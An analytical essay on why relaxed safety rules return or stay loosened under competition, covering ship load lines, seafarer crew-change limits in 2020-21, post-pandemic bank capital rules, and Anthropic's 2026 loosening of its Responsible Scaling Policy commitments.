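A strict British load line could have handed cargo to foreign ships. In 1906 Britain required foreign ships to carry a load line too if they visited its ports, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Samuel Plimsoll and ship safety*. (The Lloyd's Register Foundation dates this requirement to 1876.)

The United States had no load line law until 1929. A 1930 trade journal in the archive Maritime History of the Great Lakes described American ships as using foreign ports "under sufferance" because they had no load line marks. According to another article in the archive, the US Commissioner of Navigation, A. J. Tyrer, reported after the law passed that American ships could for the first time enter foreign ports on "a legal parity with other ships". Access to foreign ports was clearly a benefit of adopting the marks, but Tyrer did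 not say that it was Congress's reason for passing the law.

The *International Convention Respecting Load Lines, 1930* (1930) gave all its members a common standard from July 1932. It covered most ships of 150 tons or more on international voyages. Each government had its own ships surveyed and marked, and gave each one a certificate that the other members had to accept. When a ship entered a foreign port, officers there could ask for the certificate. If it was valid, they could check only three things:

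- whether the ship was loaded deeper than its certificate allowed;
- whether the mark on the hull was where the certificate put it;
- whether the ship had changed so much since its survey that it was plainly dangerous to life.

Port officers could therefore enforce the limit but not set it. If a government gave its ships generous certificates, foreign officers had little ground to object unless a ship was obviously unsafe.

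Countries gained little by staying outside the convention, because members could still apply their own laws to non-members' ships. An owner could not escape British load line rules in a British port by registering his ship in a country that had not joined. The whalers in Schelling's example had no such power over ships outside their agreement.

### Deeper loading in 1941

By October 1939 the British government had received suggestions for relaxing the load line rules, and the Minister of Shipping said they would need very close examination, according to Hansard's *Plimsoll Line*. As late as March 1941 one of his successors told the Commons that the load line was "most certainly" still operating (Hansard, 1941).

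By April the government had decided to let open shelter-deck ships load deeper. These ships had an upper deck with openings that could let in the sea. The convention measured freeboard from the highest complete deck with permanent means of closing all its openings, so this upper deck did not count. Once the openings had proper covers, the deck counted and the ship could have a deeper load mark. The relaxation therefore followed the convention's method, though this did not show that the ships were strong enough.

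R. J. Taylor, an MP, thought the extra weight would weaken the ships. He told the Commons that they would also be slower and suffer more deck damage in bad weather, and asked how the government would protect the crews from injury and death. Major Dugdale replied for the government that the change would apply only to ships whose structure could take it. The increase in depth would be at most twelve inches, and owners would use it only in exceptional trades and conditions, according to Hansard (1941).

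In August another MP asked about the "anxiety roused by the raising of the Plimsoll line". Colonel Llewellin, for the Ministry of War Transport, promised "a very full regard" for the safety of ships and crews, but he gave no details (Hansard, 1941).

The United States went further and suspended the convention altogether. Documents listed in the U.S. State Department's *Suspension of the Load Line Convention for the duration of the emergency* show that it discussed the idea with Britain and Cuba first. On 9 August 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt proclaimed that the convention no longer bound the United States "for the duration of the present emergency". The State Department said eight Latin American members had agreed: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, Mexico, Panama, Peru and Uruguay.

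Congress had already passed an act on 3 July allowing different load lines during the national emergency, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 46.-Shipping*. But an act of Congress could not release the United States from a treaty. Francis Biddle, the acting Attorney General, advised Roosevelt that a treaty stops binding a country when the conditions behind it have essentially changed.

*The Attorney General Invokes Rebus Sic Stantibus* (1942), an editorial comment published by the American Society of International Law, disputed this. The convention required every member to consent to any change, so the consent of eight was not enough. The comment also cited legal writers who held that a state could not release itself from a treaty by citing changed conditions, and that the doctrine usually ended treaties rather than suspending them. It was also not clear why the United States wanted the suspension.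 The government was sending oil up the American coast in its own tankers for shipment to Britain, but the convention did not cover voyages between American ports.

### The return to the old marks

On 21 December 1945, President Harry Truman revoked the suspension, effective 1 January 1946. Truman (1945) gave no reason except that the suspension was "no longer necessary or desirable". Roosevelt had suspended the convention in all American ports and waters, so the revocation also allowed American officers to check foreign ships again.

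The date when British ships returned to their old marks is less certain. In 1945 officials planned to revoke a wartime regulation on the "loading of certain ships in special circumstances" once fighting had ended in all theatres of war, according to History Commons' *Summary of Proposals for Revocation or Retention of Defence Regulations*. This may have been the regulation that allowed deeper loading. If it was, and officials kept to their plan after Japan surrendered that August, British ships were back at their old marks by about the same time as American ones.

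Britain also kept its ordinary load line law throughout the war. The Ministry of War Transport's *Load Line Rules, 1941* (1941) took effect on 22 August 1941 and still required owners to have their ships surveyed, marked and certified. The rules were based on a 1932 act that put the convention into British law. The ministry amended them in November 1946, but only on technical matters such as hatch covers and discharge pipes, and after agreeing the changes with the industry (Hansard, 1946). Britain therefore seems to have been able to return to the old marks simply by withdrawing a wartime permission, without passing a new law.

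Other members of the convention may have had little to restore. Roosevelt suspended it only for the United States, so the others remained legally bound to one another. The eight Latin American governments had agreed to the American suspension, but that does not necessarily mean their own ships loaded deeper.

### Why this was easier than restoring the eight-hour day

When the United States restored the convention, many shipowners were not yet competing for cargo. Soon after the United States entered the war, Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed to pool British and American shipping, with each government directing its own share, according to a British official history on ibiblio. In December 1945 most British dry-cargo ships were still on charter to the government, which planned to release them as their voyages ended after 2 March 1946, two months after the American restoration (Hansard, 1945).

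Owners would still need licences for their voyages. Sir Arthur Salter, an MP, asked whether the Ministry of War Transport would direct ships into particular trades, such as carrying wheat across the North Atlantic. The minister, Alfred Barnes, said that control would be "directive rather than negative". An owner whose ship went where the ministry sent it had much less to fear from a rival whose ship could carry 500 more tons.

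The extra cargo capacity from deeper loading still had some value. Barnes justified the licences by citing Britain's "limited shipping resources", so a surplus of ships does not explain why Britain, at least, gave up deeper loading. The governments could accept losing some capacity because they decided which cargoes went first. A private owner would have had to compare the lost freight with his rivals' earnings.

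Roosevelt had suspended the treaty instead of leaving it, a legal method that the editorial comment criticised but that probably also made it easier for the United States to return. The convention allowed members to leave on twelve months' notice, but if the United States had done so, it would have had to negotiate its way back in. The suspension took effect at once, and Truman needed only one proclamation and eleven days to reverse it.

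A new agreement would have taken far longer. The 1930 convention came into force two years after governments signed it, and the 1966 convention that replaced it took more than two. IMO's *International Convention on Load Lines* reports that four sets of amendments to the 1966 convention, adopted between 1971 and 1983, never came into force, because two-thirds of the members had to accept them and too few did. In 1988 governments agreed that amendments would take effect unless a third of the members rejected them, but that agreement took more than eleven years to come into force.

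The load line convention already had members, certificates and inspectors. In the 1920s, by contrast, European governments were trying to win ratifications for a convention on working hours that most of them had never joined, while their manufacturers competed for exports. Load lines also did not require complete trust in foreign governments, because port officers could see how deep a ship sat by looking at its side, whereas nobody could check a German factory's overtime so directly.

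The effect of port inspections in 1946 is less clear. They would have discouraged owners from loading ships beyond their certified limits, but government control of shipping may have been enough to prevent that by itself. The pandemic is a better test of what one country's ports can do, because private companies were running the ships in 2020.

### Eleven months on board

Under the Maritime Labour Convention of 2006, a seafarer may normally serve at most 11 months aboard without leave. Crews who stay much longer become exhausted, and their mental and physical health suffers, according to gCaptain's *Over 300 Entities Sign Declaration to Help Resolve the Crew Change Crisis* (2021). Tired crews also make accidents more likely.

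When COVID-19 closed borders in 2020, many shipowners could not get replacement crews to their ships or send the old crews home. In June the Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA), which inspects foreign ships in Australian ports, introduced temporary rules, as gCaptain (2020) reports. It accepted up to 14 months aboard, according to the law firm HFW, but looked more closely at working conditions and at owners' plans to get people home. A later version of the rules required the seafarer's written agreement to the extension and a plan from the owner to send that person home within a month.

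The problem was mainly travel at first, but cost increasingly added to it. A charterer that hires a ship by the day usually decides where it goes. If the owner sends the ship to another port to change crews, the charterer may refuse to pay for the lost days or claim damages for the delay. Some charterers went further and used "no crew change" clauses, which IMO condemned in December 2020.

Suppose a charterer pays $15,000 a day for a ship, and the owner needs four extra days to reach a port where the crew can get flights home. If the charterer refuses to pay for those days, the crew change costs the owner $60,000 before any air fares, quarantine or damages. A rival that keeps its crew aboard avoids that bill and can offer the charterer a ship that will stay on its route.

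### A pledge and a port rule

On 26 January 2021 more than 300 companies and organisations launched a joint promise to solve the problem. *The Neptune Declaration on Seafarer Wellbeing and Crew Change* committed them to a "shared responsibility" for ending the crisis. According to Royal Museums Greenwich, it set out four steps:

1. treating seafarers as key workers and giving them priority for vaccines;
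2. putting health rules for safe crew changes into practice;
3. getting ship operators and charterers to work together more closely;
4. keeping flights running between the main ports and the countries that seafarers come from.

The signatories acknowledged that good health procedures for crew changes would raise costs in the short term, but they expected the procedures to make disruption to trade less likely. They were trying to restore safety limits together. If every owner paid the extra cost and every charterer accepted it, nobody would lose business by changing crews.

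The most useful signatures came from customers that hire many ships. BP, Cargill, Rio Tinto and Shell all signed, according to *Neptune Declaration resets expectation, accountability on maritime industry to act* (2021) by the ITF, the seafarers' union federation. An owner whose charterer had signed could ask for a diversion with more confidence, and could complain publicly if the charterer refused.

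Signing the declaration was voluntary, and a shipowner that signed gained little if its next customer had not. Lloyd's List's *Industry heavyweights reignite crew-change crisis efforts* reported doubts about how committed charterers were, and about whether existing procedures would work any better with "added corporate heft and slicker publicity". The number of signatories rose from 314 at the launch to more than 700 by March, which suggests that companies found it easy to sign but is only weak evidence that they did what they had promised.

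Australia used a rule instead. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA) had intended to end its extensions on 1 October 2020 but postponed the change as the pandemic continued. Its *Marine Notice 10/2020* (2020), issued on 11 November, set a new date of 28 February 2021, after which inspectors would again check that no seafarer served more than 11 months without a break. They would also check that contract extensions did not take anyone past that limit, so a ship that called in its crew's tenth month would not satisfy inspectors if it planned to keep the same crew into the fourteenth.

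Allan Schwartz, general manager of operations at the Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA), said there had been "sufficient time for ship operators to adjust to the COVID-19 world", according to MarineLink. Owners had another three and a half months to plan and could write the crew change into new contracts. AMSA had missed one date, so it needed to make the second one believable. On 3 February it confirmed in *Seafarers to return to pre-COVID-19 maximum period onboard* that the temporary arrangements would end on schedule.

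The Australian rule applied to ships under any flag. The Hong Kong Marine Department notified Hong Kong's ships of the rule and told them to comply so that they would not be "detained or suffer from any delay". Those ships faced the stricter limit in Australia whether or not Hong Kong restored it.

This also largely removed the competitive disadvantage of changing crews on time in the Australian trade. A charterer sending a ship to collect Australian coal had little reason to insist on a "no crew change" clause that could get the ship detained. It also could not find a cheaper owner who would ignore the limit, because inspectors would hold that owner's ship to the same rule.

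Australia did not need to persuade other governments before imposing its decision on every shipowner who wanted to use its ports. Bank regulators cannot inspect a foreign bank's lending as easily as a port can inspect a ship, so they often have to rely on reciprocity, in which other countries apply a state's stricter rule to their own banks' business in that state.

### Did either measure bring crews home?

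The available numbers are too rough to show whether either measure reduced the number of seafarers stuck on ships. gCaptain wrote in November 2020 that "hundreds of thousands" of seafarers were working beyond their original contracts. Two months later, when the Neptune Declaration appeared, *Over 300 Companies Sign 'Neptune Declaration' to Ease Crew Change Crisis* (Saul, 2021) still put the number stuck on ships at hundreds of thousands. A fall from 400,000 to 300,000 in between would fit both reports. The crisis had clearly continued after Australia announced its rule, but the rule had not yet taken effect.

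A fall in the total would not measure the Australian rule's effect very well either, because many seafarers have contracts shorter than 11 months. Someone ten months into a nine-month contract was overdue to go home, but AMSA's inspectors would have found nothing wrong. The rule could help only people close to or beyond the 11-month limit. Saul reports that there were many of them but gives no number.

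The two measures also began about a month apart and affected some of the same companies. Rio Tinto, for example, ships large amounts of iron ore from Australia, so either measure might have prompted a crew change on one of its charters. Meanwhile, vaccination was beginning, and the UN General Assembly had urged all countries in December to treat seafarers as key workers. A fall in the number of overdue crews in 2021 could have come from any of these.

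Competition was also only part of the problem. The Neptune signatories blamed a shortage of flights and authorities who saw seafarers as an infection risk. AMSA could make it more expensive for owners to stop trying to change crews, but neither AMSA nor a charterer's promise could make another country let a crew land.

The Australian rule is therefore better evidence of who has to comply than of how many people it helped. At least one foreign administration warned its ships to obey it or risk detention. The declaration probably made diversions somewhat more acceptable to large charterers, but an owner could still lose business to a rival whose customer had not signed it.

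### Where a port's power ends

A port can enforce its rule only against ships that call there. Owners had little choice about calling at Australian ports, since they could not collect Australian iron ore anywhere else. Ships may stop calling at a minor port that restores a strict rule before its neighbours do.

The cost of a crew change per tonne also depends on how much the ship carries. If a crew change costs $60,000 and the ship carries 170,000 tonnes of ore, the cost is about 35 cents a tonne. Iron ore sold for more than $100 a tonne in early 2021, so hardly any buyer would have gone elsewhere to save that much. For a small ship delivering 5,000 tonnes of goods to an island, the same crew change would cost $12 a tonne. The owner might drop the island from the route or charge its people more.

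The port's customers therefore bear some of the competitive penalty instead of the shipowners. Australian mines compete with Brazilian ones, and if ships charge more to visit Australia, the mines have to absorb the extra charge or pass it on. For ore the difference is trivial, which helps explain why Australia was able to act alone. A country whose ports mostly handle containers bound for somewhere else would have more to lose, because shipping lines could use a neighbouring port instead.

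Owners can also send their best ships to the strict port. A company with ten ships could send the three with the most rested crews to Australia and leave the others on routes where nobody checks. That would put the safer ships in Australian waters without helping the company's other crews. Neighbouring countries can make this harder by enforcing the same limit from the same date, which leaves owners fewer places to send a ship that breaks it.

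How far a strict port's rule affects ships elsewhere depends on the rule. A ship can load to its proper mark for a voyage to that port, then load too deeply for the next voyage. A crew change has a longer effect, because once an owner has replaced a crew to enter Australia, the new crew can serve for months before the limit matters again, wherever the ship goes.

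## Why did some bank safety rules return after the pandemic while others waited?

In the spring of 2020 regulators loosened or postponed three sets of rules on how much capital banks must hold. An American exemption ended on schedule a year later, and Britain had rebuilt its capital buffer by July 2023. But the last part of Basel III, an international agreement, was still not fully in force in the EU, Britain or the United States at the start of December 2026.

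A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders, including profits it has kept, rather than from depositors or other lenders. Shareholders bear losses first, so a bank with more capital can lose more on bad loans and still repay its depositors.

Capital usually costs a bank more than deposits do. Suppose shareholders want a return of 10 per cent a year and depositors accept 3 per cent. If a bank has to fund 11 per cent of a £1 million loan with capital instead of 8 per cent, it replaces £30,000 of deposits with shareholders' money, which costs an extra £2,100 a year. If the bank passes this cost on, the borrower may go to a bank with a lower requirement.

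Economists disagree about how large the extra cost is. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek argue in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (2014) that tax systems favour debt and that a bank's share price tends to fall when it announces a sale of new shares, because investors cannot easily tell whether the bank is in trouble. They acknowledge that Anat Admati and other economists doubt the cost is large.

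### How much lending moves to banks with looser rules

The same study measured how much business moves when one country's regulator is stricter than others. From 1998 to 2007 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's bank regulator, set a separate minimum capital requirement for each bank. These ranged from 8 to 23 per cent of a bank's assets, weighted by risk, and averaged 10.8 per cent.

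The FSA based these decisions mostly on how a bank organised and controlled itself, and paid little attention to how fast it was lending. Changes in a bank's minimum were therefore unlikely to be responses to changes in its lending, so the economists could treat them somewhat like an experiment. They also found that losses on a bank's loans did not predict changes in its minimum.

The comparison depends on the legal form a foreign bank chooses in London. A subsidiary is a separate British company under British capital rules, while a branch is part of the foreign parent and follows the capital rules of its home country, which in most cases meant a minimum of 8 per cent. The study covered 104 banks under the FSA's capital rules and 173 foreign branches outside them.

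When the FSA raised a bank's minimum capital ratio by one percentage point, the growth of its lending to businesses outside finance fell by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points over about a year. The banks met the higher ratio by lending less and do not seem to have raised new capital.

Foreign branches then lent more. For each 1 per cent by which tighter rules cut the lending growth of the regulated banks serving the same industries, a branch's own lending growth rose by about 3 per cent. But branches were small. The average branch lent £630 million, against £9.5 billion for the average regulated bank. Allowing for the larger number of branches, the share of the lost lending that they replaced was:

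3.0 × (0.63 ÷ 9.5) × (173 ÷ 104) ≈ 0.33

If the regulated banks cut their lending by £300 million, the branches lent about £100 million more. The leakage may be higher, because the estimate leaves out loans from banks abroad and money companies raised by selling bonds. The estimate is also a poor guide to lost profit, since a bank that gives up its least profitable loans loses less profit than the drop in lending suggests.

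A bank under stricter rules may be most at risk of losing business to competitors under a different regulator. In a preliminary test, Aiyar and colleagues found no significant sign that regulated banks lent more when the FSA raised another regulated bank's minimum requirement. They suggest that branches were better placed to step in because their requirements were about three percentage points lower. This evidence is weak because they did not publish the results in full.

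Two further findings are worrying for a country that wants to restore a capital rule alone. Branches seemed to respond more strongly when British requirements rose than when they fell, although the statistical support for this was weak. Early results from a follow-up study also suggested that leakage was larger within banking groups that had both a British subsidiary and a branch, because these groups could avoid part of a stricter rule by moving loans from one to the other, without losing customers.

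### An American exemption that ended on time

Most capital rules require less capital against safer assets. The supplementary leverage ratio, an American rule for large banks, does not adjust for risk. It is a bank's capital divided by its total exposures, so a US government bond counts as much as a restaurant loan of the same size.

This became a problem in March 2020, when the market for US government bonds (Treasuries) was under strain and customers were depositing large amounts of cash. On 1 April the Federal Reserve (2020), America's central bank, let bank holding companies exclude Treasuries and their deposits at the Federal Reserve from the calculation until 31 March 2021. In May regulators offered a similar exemption to the deposit-taking banks that these companies own.

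At the time, the largest American banking groups needed capital equal to at least 5 per cent of their exposures. Suppose one had $50 billion of capital and $1,000 billion of exposures, exactly the minimum. Under the exemption, it could buy another $200 billion of Treasuries without needing more capital. Once the exemption ended, its exposures would be $1,200 billion and its ratio about 4.2 per cent. It would have to add $10 billion of capital or sell $200 billion of assets.

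Banks and their trade associations asked for an extension, while Senators Elizabeth Warren and Sherrod Brown urged the regulators to refuse. On 19 March 2021 the Federal Reserve (2021) announced that the exemption for holding companies would expire as planned. The exemption for deposit-taking banks expired on the same day as the one for holding companies, according to *Temporary supplementary leverage ratio changes to expire as scheduled* (2021), a joint release by the Federal Reserve and two other regulators.

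The exemption also covered the American holding companies of foreign banks, according to regreport.info's *Fed will temporarily remove Treasury securities reserve bank deposits* (2020), so they lost it at the same time as their American rivals, and no bank had to return to the stricter rule first. Fear of facing a stricter rule than their rivals therefore doesn't easily explain why the banks asked for more time. They would probably have preferred the looser rule even if it applied to everyone.

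The American ratio did not apply to foreign banks' branches in the United States, and the European Central Bank let euro-area banks leave their central bank deposits out of a similar ratio until March 2022. The United States was therefore restoring its rule before some of its competitors. It could probably bear the competitive disadvantage because the assets involved were easy to sell. A bank can sell Treasuries in days and has no long contracts to wait out.

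### Britain's buffer and the foreign banks that share it

Britain relaxed its countercyclical capital buffer, which regulators had always meant to vary. Banks build up this extra capital in good times so that they can absorb losses and keep lending in bad ones. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee sets the buffer every quarter as a percentage of banks' risk-weighted lending in Britain.

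In March 2020 the buffer stood at 1 per cent and was due to reach 2 per cent by December. The Bank of England (2020) immediately cut it to zero. It estimated that this would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses, 13 times banks' net lending to them in 2019.

The committee set no date for the buffer's return. It expected to hold the rate at zero for at least 12 months, and since banks normally get a year's notice of an increase, no increase would take effect before March 2022. In June 2020 it said the pace of the return would depend on how much capital banks lost and how well they could rebuild it while still lending, according to LexBlog's *BoE record of the Financial Policy Committee June 2020* (2020).

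Banks lost much less than regulators had feared. In December 2021 the committee announced that the buffer would return to 1 per cent a year later. In July 2022 it announced an increase to 2 per cent from July 2023, as reported in MNI's *Bank's FSR highlights resilience of UK banks but sees downside risks*. The buffer reached 2 per cent about two and a half years later than the committee had planned before the pandemic.

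The year's notice made restoring the buffer less harmful to the economy. The Bank of England's *The Financial Policy Committee's approach to setting the countercyclical capital buffer* (2023) explains that raising capital does less harm when banks can keep more of their profits instead of selling new shares. The penalty for falling short is also fairly mild. A bank that has used up part of its buffers may pay out at most 60 per cent of its profits in dividends and bonuses, and this limit falls to zero as the shortfall grows.

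The higher buffer would have given foreign branches another advantage over British banks without foreign cooperation. Basel III addresses this through reciprocity, which, unlike port state control, relies on foreign regulators for enforcement.

Each bank's buffer rate is the average of the rates in the countries where it lends, weighted by how much it lends in each. If half of a bank's lending is in Britain, where the rate is 2 per cent, and half is in a country with a rate of 1 per cent, its rate is 1.5 per cent. A French bank with £10 billion of risk-weighted loans in Britain therefore has to hold £200 million against them, just as a British bank would. France's regulators enforce this, even if they have set a lower rate for loans in France.

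Reciprocity stops a country from losing business to foreign banks when it raises its buffer, but it does not remove differences between countries' other capital rules. If a British bank has a minimum of 11 per cent and a foreign branch's parent has a minimum of 8 per cent, a 2 per cent buffer raises these to 13 and 10, and the branch keeps its three-point advantage.

The arrangement has other limits. Countries that follow Basel III must match each other's rates only up to 2.5 per cent. In 2023 the Bank of England called experience with reciprocity "mixed across jurisdictions". The buffer also does not apply to non-bank lenders, such as private credit funds. If business moves to them, the committee can recommend other measures, but it cannot ask a foreign bank regulator to help.

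Aiyar and colleagues found that foreign branches replaced some of the lending that other banks cut when their capital requirements rose, and they expected reciprocity to prevent this. If it has, raising the buffer should now reduce total lending by more than it would have in the period they studied.

### The rules that kept waiting

Central bankers and regulators agreed on the final Basel III standards in 2017 in response to the financial crisis of 2008. Large banks may use their own models to estimate how risky their assets are, and lower estimates reduce the capital they need. The standards restrict these models. Suppose the standard method puts a bank's risk-weighted assets at £100 billion and its own model puts them at £60 billion. Once the standards are fully phased in, the bank has to use at least £72.5 billion. With a capital requirement of 10 per cent, it would then need £7.25 billion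 of capital instead of £6 billion.

Countries were supposed to apply the standards from January 2022. In March 2020 the group of central bank governors and supervisors that oversees the Basel Committee moved the date to January 2023, so that banks and regulators could concentrate on the pandemic. This postponed a stricter rule rather than relaxing one already in force, so strictly there was nothing to restore. But the first country to apply the standards faces the same competitive problem as a country that restores a relaxed standard alone.

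None of the three met the new date:

| | Successive starting dates | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU | January 2025 for most rules; for the trading rules, January 2025, then 2026, then 2027 | Most rules in force since January 2025; trading rules still to come |
| Britain | January 2025, July 2025, January 2026, then January 2027 | Rules due on 1 January 2027, with part of the trading rules planned for 2028 |
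| United States | July 2025, under a 2023 proposal | A new proposal from March 2026 awaiting a final vote |

The European Commission said it delayed the trading rules so that European banks could compete on equal terms with foreign banks, especially American ones. When Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) moved its start date to 2027, it cited uncertainty about when the United States would act. Similarly, in the 1920s France refused to be bound by the convention on the eight-hour working day until Britain and Germany had ratified it.

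The EU went ahead with the lending rules but delayed the trading rules, which fits the competitive explanation well. A bakery in Lyon usually borrows from a nearby bank, so a stricter rule on such loans drives little business abroad. A pension fund that wants to trade bonds or derivatives can deal with a bank in New York almost as easily as with one in Paris, so a stricter trading rule is likely to drive away much more. Britain's decision fits less well, because it delayed the rules on ordinary lending too.

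American regulators were not waiting for others to act. Their 2023 proposal would have raised core capital requirements for affected bank holding companies by an estimated 16 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). A softer version in 2024 would have raised them by 9 per cent for the largest banks. In March 2026 the agencies rescinded the 2023 proposal and issued three new ones. Schroeder (2026) reports in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year.

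### What happens if nobody acts

The American exemption and the Basel postponement both had set dates, but only the exemption's date held. The main reason seems to be that the exemption would end if officials did nothing. The leverage ratio was already American law and the exemption was a temporary exception to it, so the old calculation returned on 1 April 2021 without a vote. Anyone who wanted to keep the exemption had to persuade regulators to issue a new rule and defend it publicly.

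The Basel date, by contrast, depended on each member writing its own rules, because the Basel Committee cannot make law. If a government did nothing, its banks kept the looser rules. Opponents only had to slow the process, and each country's delay gave the others a reason to delay too.

Britain's buffer would also have stayed at zero if the committee had done nothing. But the committee could raise it alone, without Parliament's agreement. It had to set the rate again every quarter and publish its decision, so it could not let the matter drop. Because of reciprocity, it did not have to wait for other countries to raise their buffers first. The ministers who could have brought Britain's 1942 workshop law into force also had the power to act alone, but they never used it. The committee had a standing duty to protect the financial system, and banks had enough profit to rebuild the buffer.

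A fixed end date is therefore a useful remedy when three conditions hold:

- The strict rule is still law, so it applies again when the exception lapses.
- The exception ends for all important competitors on the same day.
- Officials are willing to refuse an extension.

The last condition is the hardest to guarantee. American regulators also gave chicken plants one-year waivers to run faster lines, then extended them twice. An end date can also come too early. If Treasuries had still been hard to trade in March 2021, restoring the strict ratio might have made things worse, and regulators would have had good reason to extend the exemption. They could reduce this risk by setting a short period and requiring published evidence for each extension.

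### Did banks simply dislike the new rules?

The Basel delays may have had more to do with the rules themselves than with competition. American banks campaigned against the 2023 proposal even though it would have covered all their large domestic competitors, so fear of being held to stricter rules than others was probably not their only reason.

Many people outside the banks also thought the proposal was too strict or badly designed. In *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026), the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, welcomed the decision to replace the proposal. The Federal Reserve's move from 16 per cent to 9 per cent suggests that officials had accepted some of the criticism, although they were also under heavy political pressure.

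Large banks also compete with mortgage companies that take no deposits. These companies do not have to follow bank capital rules, and they already make most American home loans. A bank could therefore oppose a rule even if it bound every other bank, because it could still lose business to these companies. Wiener (2026) argues in *New Basel endgame rules will make banks competitive in mortgages again* that the revised proposal would raise banks' returns on mortgages and bring them back into a market they had pulled back from.

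The explanation probably differs by country. The American delay looks mainly like a dispute over how strict the rules should be, because the United States had no important competitor to wait for. In Europe and Britain, the American delay was at least a plausible reason to wait, and regulators openly cited it. European banks that already disliked the rules had a strong incentive to cite it too.

A final American rule would help distinguish between the two motives. If competition held the EU and Britain back, they should apply their remaining rules soon after the United States applies its own. If they ask for further delays or weaken the rules, competition was probably not the main obstacle. The result will be harder to interpret if the American rule is much looser than the Basel standards, since European banks would then still face a cost that their American rivals do not.

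### Restored rules can be loosened again

On the day it let the leverage exemption expire, the Federal Reserve promised to reconsider the ratio. Banks now held far more cash at the central bank than when regulators designed the rule, and the Federal Reserve wanted it to remain effective "in an environment of higher reserves", according to regreport.info's *Agencies to allow temporary change to SLR to expire* (2021). It added that no change should weaken bank capital requirements overall.

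In November 2025 American regulators loosened the ratio for the largest banks. They kept Treasuries in the calculation but reduced the extra amount that these banks had to hold above the basic 3 per cent. For holding companies, it fell from two percentage points to half of a surcharge that varies with each bank's importance to the financial system. Bowman said that by October 2026 banks were using the extra room to buy more Treasuries (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*). The 2020 exemption was also partly meant to let banks buy more Treasuries, but the 2025 change has no end date.

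The strict calculation therefore lasted about four and a half years after it returned. The end date still worked, because regulators had to propose the new rule, take comments and defend it as a permanent policy instead of letting an emergency measure continue. But an end date only brings a rule back, and can't stop regulators from changing their minds later.

Britain has kept its countercyclical capital buffer at 2 per cent, most recently on 26 November 2026, as Yicai's *英国央行：将逆周期缓冲资本率维持在2%不变* (2026) reports. On the same day, the Bank of England proposed cutting large banks' main capital requirements by about half a percentage point of risk-weighted assets, according to Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026). For a bank with £100 billion of such assets, the cut would be about £500 million. The PRA will also consider lower minimums for lending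 within Britain to offset the 2 per cent buffer.

There is a reasonable case for the part of this that moves capital from the minimum to the buffer. A bank must meet its minimum at all times, but regulators can release a buffer in a crisis, so the move makes more capital usable when banks need it. The Bank also warned that cutting requirements much further would endanger financial stability.

Competition was one of the government's motives. A month earlier, HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026) had told the Bank that Britain's rules must be "internationally competitive" and asked for reforms as quickly as possible. Yet the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned of a growing risk that several weaknesses in the financial system could cause trouble at the same time. If the proposals go through, large British banks will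 still hold the full buffer they lost in 2020, but less capital overall than the current rules require.

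## Does the argument hold for AI developers that have loosened their safety commitments?

In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, gave up a promise to hold back any model it could not make safe enough. The pressure came from commercial rivals and from competition between the United States and China, and no government had declared an emergency.

The word "relaxation" fits AI companies' loosened safety commitments less neatly than it fits load lines or bank capital. Governments that relax a rule because of a war or a pandemic often promise to restore it when the emergency ends. The race between AI companies has no expected end date, and nobody had set a date for restoring the old commitments. There was also no common rule to restore, because each company had written its own. But a company that wants to return to a stricter commitment still faces the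 same question of whether its rivals will follow.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce stronger protection against misuse and theft, or stop if it could not.

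The February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised only the first. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July update, says of the recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. It therefore gave up the promise before competition had forced it to choose, so the change provides no evidence of how large the competitive penalty would have been.

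Anthropic's old promise also had an exception. From October 2024, a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the danger and press the American government to regulate. The 2026 policy no longer requires a rival to have created that risk first.

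In place of the old promise, Anthropic made three competitor-contingent commitments:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
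| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safety measure, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 Anthropic had announced that it met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its own research, so the first two commitments no longer concern a distant future.

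The first two commitments probably don't bind Anthropic now. The first applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody will soon catch up. It can hardly have that evidence, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The second applies only if every competitor at the frontier is careful. The most likely situation is a close race in which some companies are careful and others are not, and in that case only the third and weakest commitment applies.

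Anthropic can still choose to be stricter. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, according to its list of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). But being free to pause does not commit it to pausing, so rivals cannot rely on it to do so.

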